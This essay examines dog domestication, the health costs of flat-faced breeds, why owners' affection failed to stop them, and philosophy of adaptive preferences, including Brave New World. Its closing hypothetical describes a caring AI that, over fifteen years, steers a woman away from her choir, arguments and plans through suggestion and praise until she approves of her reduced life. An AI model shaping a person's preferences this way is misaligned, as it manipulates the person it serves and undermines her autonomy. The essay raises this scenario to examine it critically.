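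A dog that looks back at a person during a task it can't solve may not be asking for help. In *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task*, Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2020) gave 20 pet dogs in Austria and 31 free-ranging dogs in Morocco four upturned containers of food, one of them fixed to the board so that the dogs couldn't get the food. In some trials a person was nearby, in some there was a life-size cardboard cutout of a man, and in others the dog was alone. A dog that wanted help should give up sooner when someone is there to give it, but the dogs worked at the fixed container for about as long with a person present as without one. They seem to have given up first and then looked at whatever stood out most, although the pets looked longer at the person than at the cutout.

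Wynne's explanation does not easily account for the free-ranging dogs, which were not raised in people's homes but in both studies gave up about as soon as pets did. That points to heredity, as does a comparison of breeds in *Wolf-like or dog-like*, where 14 of 17 dogs of a wolf-like breed never looked at people while the task was solvable, unlike the German shepherds and Labradors. Experience matters too. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues cite research in which Labradors from kennels, with little human contact, looked at people later and more briefly than pet Labradors did, and dogs trained for agility contests looked at people more than untrained pets did. Most likely, domestication made dogs less persistent, and what people reward affects where a dog turns after it gives up.

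### Genes for sociability

People with Williams-Beuren syndrome are missing a stretch of one copy of chromosome 7 and are extremely sociable. *Structural variants in genes associated with human Williams-Beuren syndrome underlie stereotypical hypersociability* (vonHoldt and colleagues, 2017) examined the corresponding stretch of DNA in dogs and wolves and found 89 places where some animals had an extra piece of DNA and others did not. A later review, *WBSCR Locus*, reports that four of these were reliably associated with how much attention dogs paid to social stimuli. One of the four lies in the gene GTF2I. People whose deletion spares that gene are not unusually sociable, according to another review, *The sociability spectrum*, and mice with only one working copy of it are more sociable than normal.

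This doesn't mean that dogs have the syndrome. Patients lack one copy of whole genes, while the dogs differ by short insertions. The dog sample was also small, and how the variants might work remains unclear. Tandon and colleagues examined brain tissue from six elderly male dogs and found that the GTF2I variant was associated with a difference in how the DNA folds around the gene, but not with a difference in the gene's overall activity.

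If the link is confirmed, it would help explain how dogs and wolves diverged so quickly. vonHoldt and colleagues suggest that selection acted on a few neighbouring genes with large effects. A strong interest in people could then spread much faster than if hundreds of genes each had a small effect.

### Eyebrows

Dogs also influenced the people who kept them. People gave food, shelter and a chance to breed to the animals they liked, so selection favoured whatever made people like a dog. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, thought a muscle above the eyes was an example. They dissected the faces of six dogs and four grey wolves and found that the dogs had a muscle that raises the inner eyebrow, where the wolves had only a few fibres or a tendon. The researchers also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine wolves for about two minutes each while a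 stranger stood in front of them. The median dog raised its inner eyebrows ten times and the median wolf twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements.

The movement makes a dog's eyes look larger, more like an infant's, and resembles an expression people make when they are sad. Kaminski and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Waller and colleagues found that the more often shelter dogs made the movement, the sooner they found new homes. No other facial movement had that effect. Kaminski and colleagues proposed that people had cared more for dogs that made it, perhaps without noticing why, and that the muscle spread as a result.

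Later dissections make that history unlikely. *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* (2024) found that coyotes have a well-developed version of the muscle. Sexton, Diogo and colleagues also concluded in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids* (2024) that such muscles are not unique to dogs. In *Beyond Domestication* (2026), de Souza‐Junior, Souza and colleagues found the muscle in all 12 animals they examined from four wild South American species, whose ancestors separated from those of wolves and dogs 9 to 10 million years ago. The muscle is probably old, and grey wolves may have lost most of it.

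Domestication may still have changed how dogs' faces move, because their facial muscles contain more fast-acting fibres than wolves' do. But de Souza‐Junior and colleagues also cite evidence that the eyebrow movement accompanies an eye movement in 94% of cases and is more frequent when the dog isn't interacting with anyone. The dog may only be looking up, but people respond to the expression anyway, so the rehoming result can be right even if the explanation about the muscle is wrong. People's response affects later generations only if the rehomed dogs have puppies, which neutering prevents.

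The economist Tyler Cowen sees dogs' success with people as a hopeful precedent for AI, with AI as the dog and people still the owners. In Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), he points out that dogs got people to pay for toys, clothes and advanced surgery by being easy to love. Chatbots might succeed in the same way, since users will keep and recommend the ones that please them most.

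If people came to depend on AI as dogs depend on people, they might hope their charm would protect them. Dogs' experience is only partly encouraging. Their appeal won them food and medical care but no say in which dogs had puppies, and Cowen himself mentions how many dogs people have spayed. Appeal can even cause harm, as it has with the pug's flat face.

### Being left alone

Dogs that want company presumably enjoy it, but some become distressed when their owners go out. They may bark or howl for long periods, pace, soil the floor or tear at the door. Estimates of how many dogs suffer in this way vary widely, partly because they often depend on reports from owners, who will notice a chewed door frame but may never learn that their dog trembled while they were out.

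Dogs' attachment to people is probably partly hereditary. *Cooperative but Dependent*, a 2024 study of dog breeds, describes an experiment in which puppies responded more to their owner than to a stranger, while hand-raised wolves did not. Other research, however, has found signs of attachment in wolves. The 2024 study also describes dogs as highly dependent on people and says they have lost most of their inclination to cooperate with each other.

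The way people keep dogs must matter as well as breeding. The free-ranging dogs that Marshall-Pescini and colleagues tested were friendly to people, but they lived mostly on refuse and had no known bond with anyone in particular, so they had no owner to miss. A pet may have only one or two people in its life, who may be away at work. So even with an exact count of distressed dogs, we could not tell how much of the distress breeding had caused.

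Selection for friendliness doesn't seem to remove an animal's older wants. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes an experiment in which researchers selected red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of people. The birds became calmer and explored less, but they were just as motivated to perch and bathe in dust. If dogs are similar, they gained a need for human company without losing their older needs, and an owner who meets the new need may overlook the others.

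An owner can help a distressed dog by leaving it for shorter periods, training it to be alone or asking a vet about medication. Breeders could also try to produce dogs that don't mind being left. Such dogs would suit people with jobs, but breeding them raises the same doubt as breeding cats not to care about going out.

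## Why did affection not prevent the harm?

Pug owners were presumably fond of their dogs while breeders were shortening the dogs' faces. Their fondness may have caused the harm, if breeders exaggerated the features that make a dog lovable. It may have allowed the harm, if attached owners put up with illness that would otherwise have turned them against the breed. Or the harm may have had other causes, such as dog shows and the profit from selling puppies, and the owners' fondness was just not enough to prevent it.

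### What owners knew

Ignorance may largely explain why people bought flat-faced cats, but it seems to explain less about dogs. Berteselli and colleagues surveyed 278 Italian owners of Persians and exotic shorthairs, both flat-faced breeds, and 75% had not known about the breathing disorders before they got their cat. Cannas, Palestrini and colleagues (2025) put much the same questions to 320 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs in *Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!*, and 77.5% said they had known. Of these dog owners, 81% rated their own dog's health as good or excellent.

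Some owners may misremember what they knew before they became attached to a puppy. The surveys also leave out anyone who learned about the breathing disorders and bought a different breed, so these figures may understate how much information helps. Still, ignorance cannot be the main explanation for the harm to the dogs, because most of these owners knew the breed was unhealthy and thought their own dog was fine.

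### Taking illness for normal

Packer, Hendricks and Burn (2012), in *Do dog owners perceive the clinical signs related to conformational inherited disorders*, surveyed owners whose dogs had come to an English referral hospital for non-emergency care. Owners described how often their dog struggled for breath and what noises it made, then said whether it had ever had a breathing problem. More than half of the owners whose flat-faced dogs showed signs of obstructed airways said their dog had never had one, often because they thought such breathing was normal for the breed.

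A much larger survey, reported in *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* (Packer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2019), gave a similar result. It recruited 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs through social media and breed forums in the summer of 2017. By their owners' descriptions, 39% of the dogs had enough trouble breathing to suggest airway disease, but only 18% of owners said their dog had a breathing problem. Fewer than 3% reported a sleep problem. Some flat-faced dogs sleep sitting up or with a toy in their mouth to keep the airway open, which an owner can easily mistake for a charming habit.

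The dogs had a median age of just over two, and a fifth of them had already had surgery for problems related to their body shape. Yet 71% of owners rated their dog's health as very good or the best possible. When they compared their dog with others of its breed, 63% thought it healthier than average and 7% thought it less healthy. People who join a pug forum may take better care of their pugs than most, so some of them may have been right. The survey also had no comparison group, and owners of Labradors may overrate their dogs' health too.

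These owners could see the symptoms and described them accurately when asked about panting or gagging, but they used the wrong standard of comparison. If people judge a pug only against other pugs, their idea of a healthy pug will get worse along with the breed, and owners may never notice the decline. Inexperience probably adds to this. First-time dog owners in the survey were keener than experienced ones to have the same breed again, perhaps because they had never lived with a dog that breathed quietly.

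Judith Frehner, a vet, heard similar reasoning when she interviewed 16 owners in Switzerland and southern Germany for *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog?* One man told her that he had no restrictions with his dog, although in hot weather he drives it to the forest in an air-conditioned car, dresses it in a cooling waistcoat and takes it home as soon as it has relieved itself. Frehner and her co-author attribute such answers to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by changing one of them. Owners who believe they love their dog find it hard to accept that they paid for breeding that makes it suffer.

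At least one owner openly acknowledged the harm. She said of her dog's breed, "I clearly understand that it's agony breeding", and explained that she just really liked the face. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, or how common self-deception is, and owners may have played down their dogs' problems because they were talking to a vet.

### Choosing what pleases people

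The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that features of a baby's face such as a large forehead, big low-set eyes and round cheeks make adults want to look after it. He called these features the baby schema, and flat-faced dogs have most of them. Later experiments found that infant-like features make dogs, cats and teddy bears more attractive to people. *Why do people buy dogs with potential welfare problems* (Sandøe, Kondrup and colleagues, 2017) reports Archer and Monton's finding that people who were more attached to their own pets had a stronger preference for pictures of animals with such features.

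In the Italian dog survey, 95% of the owners of flat-faced dogs liked the flat face, 89% liked its resemblance to a human one, and 65% liked that the dog's looks made them feel protective. Among owners of flat-faced cats, 98% loved their cats' cuteness. So the features that make people care about an animal can also harm it. A shorter muzzle makes the face look more like a baby's, but it also leaves less room for the airway.

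Some owners also like behaviour that illness can produce. *Come for the looks, stay for the personality?* (Packer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020) reports what owners from the 2017 survey would recommend about their breed. Nearly a third of the comments praised how loving the dogs were. Others praised them for being lazy, which suits someone with a small flat and little time for walks. A dog in pain or short of breath may also prefer to lie down. Some owners found the snoring funny, and one liked the grunting because it meant they never lost the dog on a walk.

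People can contribute to this harm while caring about their dogs. A person who picks the puppy with the sweetest face, or goes back to a breeder whose last dog was so calm indoors, encourages breeders to select for whatever produced that face or calm, even if part of the cause is a defect.

### Loving a sick dog

In the 2017 survey, 93% of owners said they would choose the same breed again, and 65.5% would recommend it to someone who had never owned a dog. In Packer and colleagues' statistical model of the responses, the odds of wanting the breed again were 46% lower for each problem with breathing, heat, eating or sleep that an owner recognised. They were 2.55 times as high for each extra point of emotional closeness on a five-point scale.

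Few owners differ by a whole point in closeness. The standard deviation was about 0.6 points, and a difference of that size multiplies the odds of wanting the breed again by 2.55^0.6, or about 1.75. This almost cancels the effect of one recognised health problem, which multiplies the odds by 0.54 (1.75 × 0.54 ≈ 0.95). Even without greater closeness, the effect of illness is modest. If an owner starts with a 93% chance of wanting the breed again, two recognised problems lower it to about 80%.

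The 93% is probably too high for owners in general, because the survey allowed only a yes or a no and recruited people who liked their breed enough to discuss it online. Sandøe, Kondrup and colleagues had a better sample, because Danish law requires owners to register their dogs. They drew 750 registered owners at random for each of four small breeds: French bulldogs, Chihuahuas, Cavalier King Charles spaniels and Cairn terriers, a fairly healthy breed included for comparison. About a third of the owners they reached replied, and the researchers analysed 846 answers. Only 29% of the French bulldog owners were certain that they would get another, and 28% thought they might. Frequent illness or bad behaviour made owners less likely to want another. The share who were certain fell to 20% among owners who reported one such problem and to 12% among those who reported two.

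However, Sandøe and colleagues found that Cavalier and Chihuahua owners who reported more problems were more attached to their dogs. Nursing a sick animal may deepen the bond, or devoted owners may notice more problems. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations. If nursing does deepen the bond, some owners could become loyal to an unhealthy breed partly because it is unhealthy.

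The bond also does dogs a lot of good. Research that Packer and colleagues cite found that strongly attached owners go to the vet more often and are more likely to follow the vet's advice regardless of cost. But this care helps only the dog they already have.

### A complaint that nobody has to answer

A pug that is short of breath can slow down, pant or refuse to walk, and its owner can blame laziness or warm weather. The pug cannot say that its throat is too narrow. It has presumably never breathed easily, so it may not behave like an animal that has lost something. It also still greets its owner with delight, which the owner can easily mistake for a sign that it is healthy.

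A dog can't leave a bad arrangement or go to court, as a person sometimes can, so it has to rely on other people to object for it. The obvious candidate is the vet, but the owner pays the vet and can replace them. One pug owner in the 2017 survey wrote that their first vet had said the dog needed surgery on its nostrils. The owner thought that some vets were biased against pugs and moved to another, who never mentioned surgery. The second vet may have been right, but in either case the owner chose which vet to listen to.

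Some owners did put the dog's interests ahead of their own wishes. One woman in the Swiss and German interviews had her dog put down because it had several illnesses, and admitted that owners sometimes overlook the signs out of selfishness. Her dog's suffering influenced her because she let it. It had no effect on the breeder, who might at most lose a future sale.

### Who chose the parents?

Most pet owners never breed their dogs. In the 2017 survey, owners reported that about 31% of the female dogs and 4% of the males had produced puppies, or roughly 15% of all the dogs. Breeders did most of the selecting, and many of them had reasons other than affection.

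*Prevailing Clusters of Canine Behavioural Traits in Historical US Demand*, a 2018 study, traces the spread of the 400 or so modern breeds to the mid-nineteenth century, when new kennel clubs shifted the emphasis in breeding from function to fashion. Money has mattered too. Holland (2019), in *Acquiring a Pet Dog*, gives a price of up to £1,570 for a French bulldog puppy in Britain. *The canine welfare, public health and environmental impact of systemic under-regulation*, a review of the British puppy trade, describes an analysis of online adverts, 47% of which were for breeds prone to disorders caused by their body shape.

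Denmark's example suggests that owners share the blame with shows and profiteers. According to Sandøe and colleagues, the country has no large commercial puppy farms, its pet shops are not allowed to sell puppies, and most puppies come from people with two to four breeding dogs. Only about 20% of the French bulldogs and fewer than 10% of the Chihuahuas have a Danish Kennel Club pedigree. Yet French bulldogs had more frequent health and behaviour problems than the other three breeds. Some Danish puppies come from Eastern Europe, legally or illegally, and shows may have set the look that small breeders now copy. But once people want an unhealthy breed, it seems able to persist without shows or puppy farms.

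A breed's popularity seems to have little to do with what the dogs are like to live with. *Fashion vs. Function in Cultural Evolution* (Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues, 2013) examined American Kennel Club registrations from 1926 to 2005, covering more than 50 million dogs. Registrations of Irish setters, for example, rose from about 2,500 in 1961 to over 60,000 in 1974, then fell to about 3,000 by 1986. For 80 breeds, the study compared four measures of popularity (the total, how much it fluctuated, and how fast it rose and fell around its peak) with 14 behavioural scores from questionnaires about thousands of dogs.

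The researchers calculated 56 correlations. Only two were significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than the three or so expected by chance, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Trainable breeds were no more popular than stubborn ones. A tendency to follow people about and seek their attention did not predict popularity, and lifespan did not predict it in the 67 breeds for which the researchers had figures.

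The more popular dog breeds had more inherited disorders. Popularity itself may explain this, since vets have more chances to discover disorders in a common breed, and breeders who rush to meet a craze may use too few sires. From 1996 to 2005, breeds with more disorders lost some popularity, but Ghirlanda and colleagues calculate that the number of disorders explained only about 10% of the variation in how breeds' popularity changed. They conclude that people mostly copied one another. That counts against the idea that breeds became popular because they were especially affectionate, though the study did not test whether appealing faces drove the fashions.

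In early 2024, Youens and colleagues showed 4,899 British adults computer-made pictures of a pug, a French bulldog and a bulldog. Each breed appeared in three versions: one typical of the breed today, a moderate one with a longer muzzle and tail and fewer wrinkles, and one more extreme than the typical dog. On a scale from 1 to 10, the moderate pug averaged 5.3 for attractiveness, the typical one 3.2 and the most extreme one 2.0. The order was the same for the other two breeds, and for how much people would like to own each dog.

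Even people who had owned purebred flat-faced dogs rated the moderate pug more attractive, by 6.5 to 5.3. This is compatible with the Italian owners' fondness for flat faces, since a pug with a somewhat longer muzzle still has big eyes and a round head. If the result is right, breeders have made dogs' faces flatter than most people prefer.

These results call for caution because everyone saw the pictures in the same order, a fifth of the participants worked with animals, and questions about health and ethical breeding may have led participants toward the approved answer. Preferring a healthier dog in a questionnaire also requires no sacrifice, while a buyer has to choose from the puppies on sale, few of which have longer muzzles. Only a third of the participants thought the moderate pug was a purebred, so someone who wants a "real" pug may pass over the one they find prettier.

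Breeders could try offering healthier dogs, but those who care about shows have to please the judges. Youens and colleagues cite research in which show judges were more reluctant than owners, vets or other breeders to support measures such as health examinations for breeding dogs. The British Kennel Club estimates that only 2% of the country's dogs have ever entered a show. A small group with unusual tastes may therefore have strongly influenced what everyone else thinks a pug should look like.

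### How far affection was to blame

Affection can mean being charmed by an animal or wanting it to do well. Charm helped cause the harm. Flat-faced dogs sell partly because people find them adorable, although fashion and show judges then made the faces flatter than most people like. Wanting the dogs to do well did not cause it, since there is no sign that anyone shortened pugs' muzzles to benefit the dogs.

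Selective breeding can also do damage without affection. Chickens bred for meat go lame, and breeding them didn't require any fondness for them. Affection doesn't always lead to damage either. Cairn terriers, for example, are loved by their owners and can be healthy.

The evidence best fits the view that owners' care for their dogs allowed the harm to continue. Attached owners explained symptoms away and were more willing to buy the same breed again. This evidence consists of correlations and interviews, and nobody knows how pugs would have fared if their owners had loved them less. They might well have been bred with the same flat faces and taken to the vet less often.

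Part of the failure came from the relationship between people and dogs, in which people followed their own tastes and the dogs could not correct them. Another part came from the division of labour between breeders and owners, which might not apply to a caring AI.

Owners also tended to be concerned only about their own dog. Only about 2% of the comments in the 2017 survey gave the suffering of individual dogs as a reason not to recommend the breed. One came from a pug owner who adored pugs but hesitated to get another because she did not want to help perpetuate a breed standard that made their lives difficult.

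## Is a dependent harmed by being made content with its condition?

A carer can make a dependent content by improving its life or by getting it to want less, and the two can look the same from outside. Owners of flat-faced dogs often say their dogs are happy, and many of the dogs seem happy, but this doesn't show which of the two has happened. Philosophers have argued about this problem mostly in connection with poor and oppressed people.

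### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster made the fox his model of an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983). If satisfying preferences is all that matters, keeping the fox away from the grapes does it no wrong, since it doesn't want them. But the fox rejects the grapes only because it can't have them, so Elster concluded that satisfying preferences is a bad standard of justice.

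Elster objected to desires changing without the person noticing, but not to people deliberately training themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended. He also separated adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both a village and a city and prefers the village knows what she is turning down, so she will probably still prefer it when she can afford to live in the city. The fox has only adapted, so he would probably eat the grapes if somebody lowered the branch. An owner can run a similar test on an indoor cat by opening the door. The test is less useful after selective breeding, because a cat bred to have no interest in the outdoors would stay inside.

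The economist Amartya Sen found the same problem among deprived people. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a 1944 health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, a particularly deprived group. Sen argues that people with little hope of anything better learn to expect little and stop complaining. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes badly malnourished women in a dry region of southern India who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme told them about their situation, they began to demand water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, such as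 bodily health, whether or not people ask for them.

If a satisfied person's word doesn't count, a powerful carer with its own model of flourishing can dismiss anyone who disagrees with it. Serene Khader tried to limit this danger in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) by narrowing which preferences count as suspect. On her account, a preference is suspect if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that don't support such flourishing, and if she might give it up after examining it and living in better conditions. Khader doesn't assume that such a person is irrational, since a woman who eats last and least may be making a sensible bargain to keep her family's support. Outsiders should therefore work out with her what would be better rather than simply overrule her.

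Donald Bruckner went further in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), arguing that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is whether the person endorses them. Almost everyone adapts their wants to their options. A dancer who injures her knee may come to love teaching, and it would be odd to call that love suspect because she would never have taught with a good knee.

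That seems right about the dancer. It is less convincing if someone else has shaped both a person's preference and the values she would use to judge it, because her endorsement may also be a product of that influence. Bruckner's test also can't be applied to animals, because they can't reflect on their preferences. The debate about animals has focused instead on whether their lives go better, and its most famous case concerns chickens.

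### Blind hens

Laying hens in large flocks peck out each other's feathers and sometimes kill and eat one another. One way to reduce the damage would be to keep blind hens. Ali, in *The effect of ’rc’ mutation on the performance of chickens*, compared sighted hens with hens blinded by a natural mutation. Some had 2,000 square centimetres of floor each and others had 1,000, a little over one and a half sheets of A4 paper. According to Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014), in *The Blind Hens’ Challenge*, Ali and Cheng reported in 1985 that the blind hens laid more eggs, ate less and had less damage to their feathers and combs, and that physiological measures did not show that they were under more stress.

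The philosopher Paul Thompson made the case of blind chickens well known. In a 2001 radio interview, reproduced in his lecture slides (Thompson, *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*), he said that if the welfare of each bird is what matters, keeping blind ones would be more humane. Yet almost everyone he asked found the idea horrendous. He uses "blind chickens" to mean any attempt to relieve animals' stress by using genetics to dull their senses, remove their drives or alter their normal behaviour. Other philosophers call this disenhancement.

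Later experiments cast doubt on whether blind hens are better off. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* describes two studies of chickens with different blinding mutations. In one, *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, 20 blind chicks stayed farther apart than 20 sighted ones, and they pecked at the air, walked in circles and stared upwards. In the other, nearly 30% of one blind line died within two weeks of hatching, compared with 4% of sighted chicks. Adults from that line spent 8.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21.2% for sighted birds. Sandøe and colleagues think it likely that the blind birds still wanted company but were worse at finding it. They also suspect that Ali and Cheng's blind hens looked well off because the sighted hens beside them were doing so badly.

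The mutation that Ali and Cheng studied may be less harmful than the others. In *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026), blind chicks with that mutation grew as heavy as sighted ones. The researchers also laid birds on their backs, held them for 15 seconds and timed how long they stayed still after release, because frightened chickens stay still longer. Overall, the blind birds got up sooner, but by ten weeks this was true only of males, and egg farmers keep females. The mutation may also suppress the freezing response by acting directly on the brain, in which case a blind bird could get up early and still be afraid.

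So this proposal would probably not make hens better off. Sandøe and colleagues concede that another one might, and argue that if it did, and nothing better were available, the burden of proof would fall on those who objected. They offer one reason for caution that depends only on welfare. If farmers could buy hens that tolerate bad barns, they might stop looking for better barns. The same could happen with any dependent that a carer can make content, since the carer loses a reason to improve its conditions.

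### Rollin's principle

Bernard Rollin, an American philosopher who wrote about farm animals, had already defended changing animals in this way. He held that every animal has a telos, a nature that gives it certain needs and interests. A pig needs to root and a hen needs to nest, and he believed that frustrating these needs wrongs the animal. But he thought people could change the nature itself: "Telos is not sacred; what is sacred are the interests that follow from it."

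Rollin limited such changes with a rule he called the conservation of welfare, which he recommends for genetic engineering in *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture* (1996). As Shriver reports the rule in *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock* (2020), engineered animals should suffer no more than their parent stock did. Thompson, in *Research ethics for animal biotechnology*, traces it to a 1986 paper in which Rollin also argued that biotechnology should make animals less likely to suffer, and accepted that this could mean making them less capable of suffering. If breeders had followed a similar rule, they could not have produced today's pugs, but they could have produced a cat with no wish to go outside, provided it was no worse off in other ways.

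The rule can miss harm when change is slow. In the earlier invented example, dogs' muzzles shortened by only 2 millimetres per generation, so a vet comparing each litter with its parents might never detect a fall in welfare. Comparing the last litter with the original dogs would avoid this, but only if somebody had kept good records of how those dogs lived. The rule also sets a low standard if the original animals were themselves doing badly, as hens in a crowded barn are.

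Others reject Rollin's focus on suffering. John Webster, a British specialist in animal husbandry whom Sandøe and colleagues quote, thinks that confining a pregnant sow in a narrow stall insults her nature even if nobody can show that she is distressed. Sandøe and colleagues reply that breeding changes an animal's nature as well. Seeing is not part of the nature of a hen bred to be blind, so her blindness doesn't frustrate it. They think Webster needs to explain why a loss matters morally if it doesn't matter to the hen. Ortiz, in *Beyond Welfare*, accepts that losing an ability need not lower an animal's welfare but argues that respect for its dignity still counts against removing abilities that are normal for its species. Ortiz thinks a large enough reduction in suffering might outweigh this reason and justify the change.

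Monsó and Hintze, in *For their own good?*, try to show what the animal itself would lose. They imagine a pig called Wilbur, altered as an embryo so that he can never feel pain, fear, boredom or any other unpleasant emotion. He still notices injuries and learns to avoid them. He can enjoy other pigs' company, but he can't miss a companion who is gone. He may be less inclined to help another pig in trouble. In an experiment they describe, rats on an anti-anxiety drug were much less likely to free a trapped rat, although they still opened a container to get chocolate. Wilbur would also never resist anything people did to him. Farm animals sometimes fight back or escape, which Monsó and Hintze regard as a way of having some say in how they are treated.

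Monsó and Hintze agree that disenhanced pigs would be better off than pigs on today's intensive farms. But they object that the change would prevent the pigs from ever having a really good life, and argue that farmers should improve the farm instead. Their argument is persuasive if the farm can be improved. Wilbur is also an extreme case. A cat that has only lost interest in going out can still be afraid, lonely or angry, so most of these losses wouldn't apply to it. Milligan (2022), in *Animal Telos and Preference Adaptation*, nevertheless connects Rollin's proposal with the problem of adaptive preferences and argues that Rollin leaves out some important harms.

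### The pug that could not have had a longer muzzle

Suppose a breeder mates two flat-faced pugs, and one of the puppies grows up short of breath. The breeder could have crossed the mother with a longer-muzzled dog instead, but then a different sperm would have fertilised the egg, producing a different puppy. For this pug, the only alternative to a flat face was never existing. If the good in her life outweighs the bad, breeding her did not make her worse off, so on the ordinary meaning of harm the breeder did not harm her, a difficulty known as the non-identity problem.

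Palmer (2012), in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?*, does not accept the conclusion that the breeder did nothing wrong, because it would permit any kind of breeding that left animals with lives barely worth living. But it is hard to say what the wrong is. One suggestion is that an animal is harmed if it is less healthy than is normal for its species. Palmer replies that people can change what is normal. If breeders made all dogs flat-faced, flat-faced dogs would no longer count as harmed under this definition.

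The explanation Palmer finds most promising is that the breeder could have made the world better by producing a healthier dog that would have enjoyed its life more. This explanation doesn't require a victim. Palmer tests it with an imaginary breeder who sells dogs that die at about two years old to parents whose children soon tire of pets. These parents wouldn't take a dog that lived longer, so the short-lived dogs don't replace healthier ones. By this reasoning, if each short life contains more pleasure than pain, the breeder has improved the world and perhaps ought to breed more of them. Most people would be appalled. They might say that the breeder is arrogant or that the parents lack the commitment a pet deserves, but Palmer points out that these criticisms are hard to defend if the dogs are no worse off and the world contains more happiness. She finds none of the explanations fully satisfactory,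 but she thinks this calls for better theory and doesn't make such breeding acceptable.

The difficulty disappears when a carer changes an animal that already exists. Palmer imagines a scientist who can either breed mice disposed to develop cancer or breed healthy mice and later give them a drug that causes the same cancer at the same age. All the mice suffer equally, but only the drugged mice are worse off than they would have been, because only they could have been healthy. Likewise, a cat loses something when its owner has it declawed, but a hen blind from conception has not lost anything. A defender of animal rights could object to blinding a sighted hen, but would find it harder to say what right breeders violate by producing a blind one.

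People's complaints would differ in the same way. If an AI persuaded parents to choose embryos likely to become placid children, those children could not say that they would otherwise have been livelier. A lively child whom an AI had made placid through years of advice and praise could make that complaint. A carer therefore cannot use the non-identity problem to excuse influence within a single life. Editing an embryo is a less clear case because the edited embryo may not be the same individual, though Monsó and Hintze assume that Wilbur is.

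### Should people have pets at all?

The legal scholar Gary Francione thinks kind treatment cannot justify domestication. In *The Case Against Pets* (2016), he and Anna Charlton argue that people bred animals to be compliant and dependent, sometimes with traits that harm them, and that a pet remains its owner's property however well the owner treats it. They live with rescued dogs and think people should look after the animals that already exist but stop breeding more. Even if only two dogs were left and every puppy could have a loving home, they wouldn't let the two breed.

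Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reply in *Zoopolis* (2011) that people who have brought animals into their society owe them membership in it. They compare this to the abolition of slavery, after which justice required that freed people and their descendants become citizens rather than disappear. They argue that domesticated animals should have a right to live where they do, to have their interests counted in community decisions, and to influence how they live. Someone who knows a dog well can learn what it wants and speak for it, as carers do for some people with severe intellectual disabilities. Donaldson and Kymlicka don't find dependence degrading, since everyone depends on others for part of their life.

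Both sides agree that a dog's happiness doesn't prove domestication was fair, but they disagree about what that history means for the dog now. Francione sees its eagerness to please as part of what people did to it. Donaldson and Kymlicka think the dog's wants are its own, whatever their origin, and that ignoring them would wrong it again. They seem right about this, since a living dog has no other wants to respect. If it wants company, its owner has a good reason to come home early. But Francione is right that a carer shouldn't use a dog's affection as a reason to produce more animals with the same disposition, and the dog's desire for company doesn't give a breeder a reason to make the next generation needier.

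### Brave New World

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes people whom a world government has designed to be content with their condition. Technicians grow embryos in bottles and starve the lowest caste, the Epsilons, of oxygen to stunt them and make them fit for menial work. Nurses give babies of a slightly higher caste electric shocks when they reach for books and flowers. Recordings played during sleep teach children to be glad of their caste, and a drug called soma relieves any remaining unhappiness. The director of the hatchery says the secret of happiness is "liking what you've got to do". The rulers' main aim is stability, but one of them, Mustapha Mond, seems to believe the system is also good for the people in it.

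A hedonist has to take Mond seriously, because by hedonist standards, if an Epsilon lift operator enjoys nearly every day, his life is going well. The hedonist can object that with an undamaged brain the Epsilon might have enjoyed music or love even more, but he might also have been miserable. Whether Mond is right then depends on which life would have been more pleasant.

On a simple desire theory, the Epsilon is doing even better, since he gets almost everything he wants. Counting only informed desires helps less than one might expect, because he wouldn't want literature even if someone described it to him in detail. A desire theorist could ask what he would want if nobody had starved his brain or conditioned him, but that person would be so different that it is unclear why his wishes should determine what is good for the Epsilon.

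An objective list theorist can say directly that the Epsilon's life is poor, because it lacks knowledge, achievement and deep relationships. This matches most readers' reaction. But it also means telling a contented man that his life is going badly, based on a list he had no part in writing. Mond could likewise judge lives by a list of his own, with stability and comfort at the top.

The Epsilon's preferences conflict with basic flourishing and he formed them in terrible conditions, but they may fail Khader's remaining test, because he might never give them up however much his conditions improved. A carer could then escape criticism by reshaping someone thoroughly enough. Khader could answer that the damage to the Epsilon's brain is itself a deprivation, whatever he prefers, and that seems right. The technicians injured an embryo that could have developed normally, so unlike the pug he is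 worse off than he would have been. If they had selected embryos with genes for dullness and cheerfulness, an Epsilon born that way would have no such complaint.

### A person who now approves

A caring AI would probably act more subtly. Suppose a woman sings in a choir, argues with her brother about politics and plans to learn Portuguese. Over fifteen years, an AI that wants her to be happy steers her towards calmer pleasures. It suggests an evening at home when she is tired and praises her when she lets an argument drop. She leaves the choir, stops arguing and forgets about Portuguese. If anyone asks, she says her old life was exhausting and she is glad to be rid of it.

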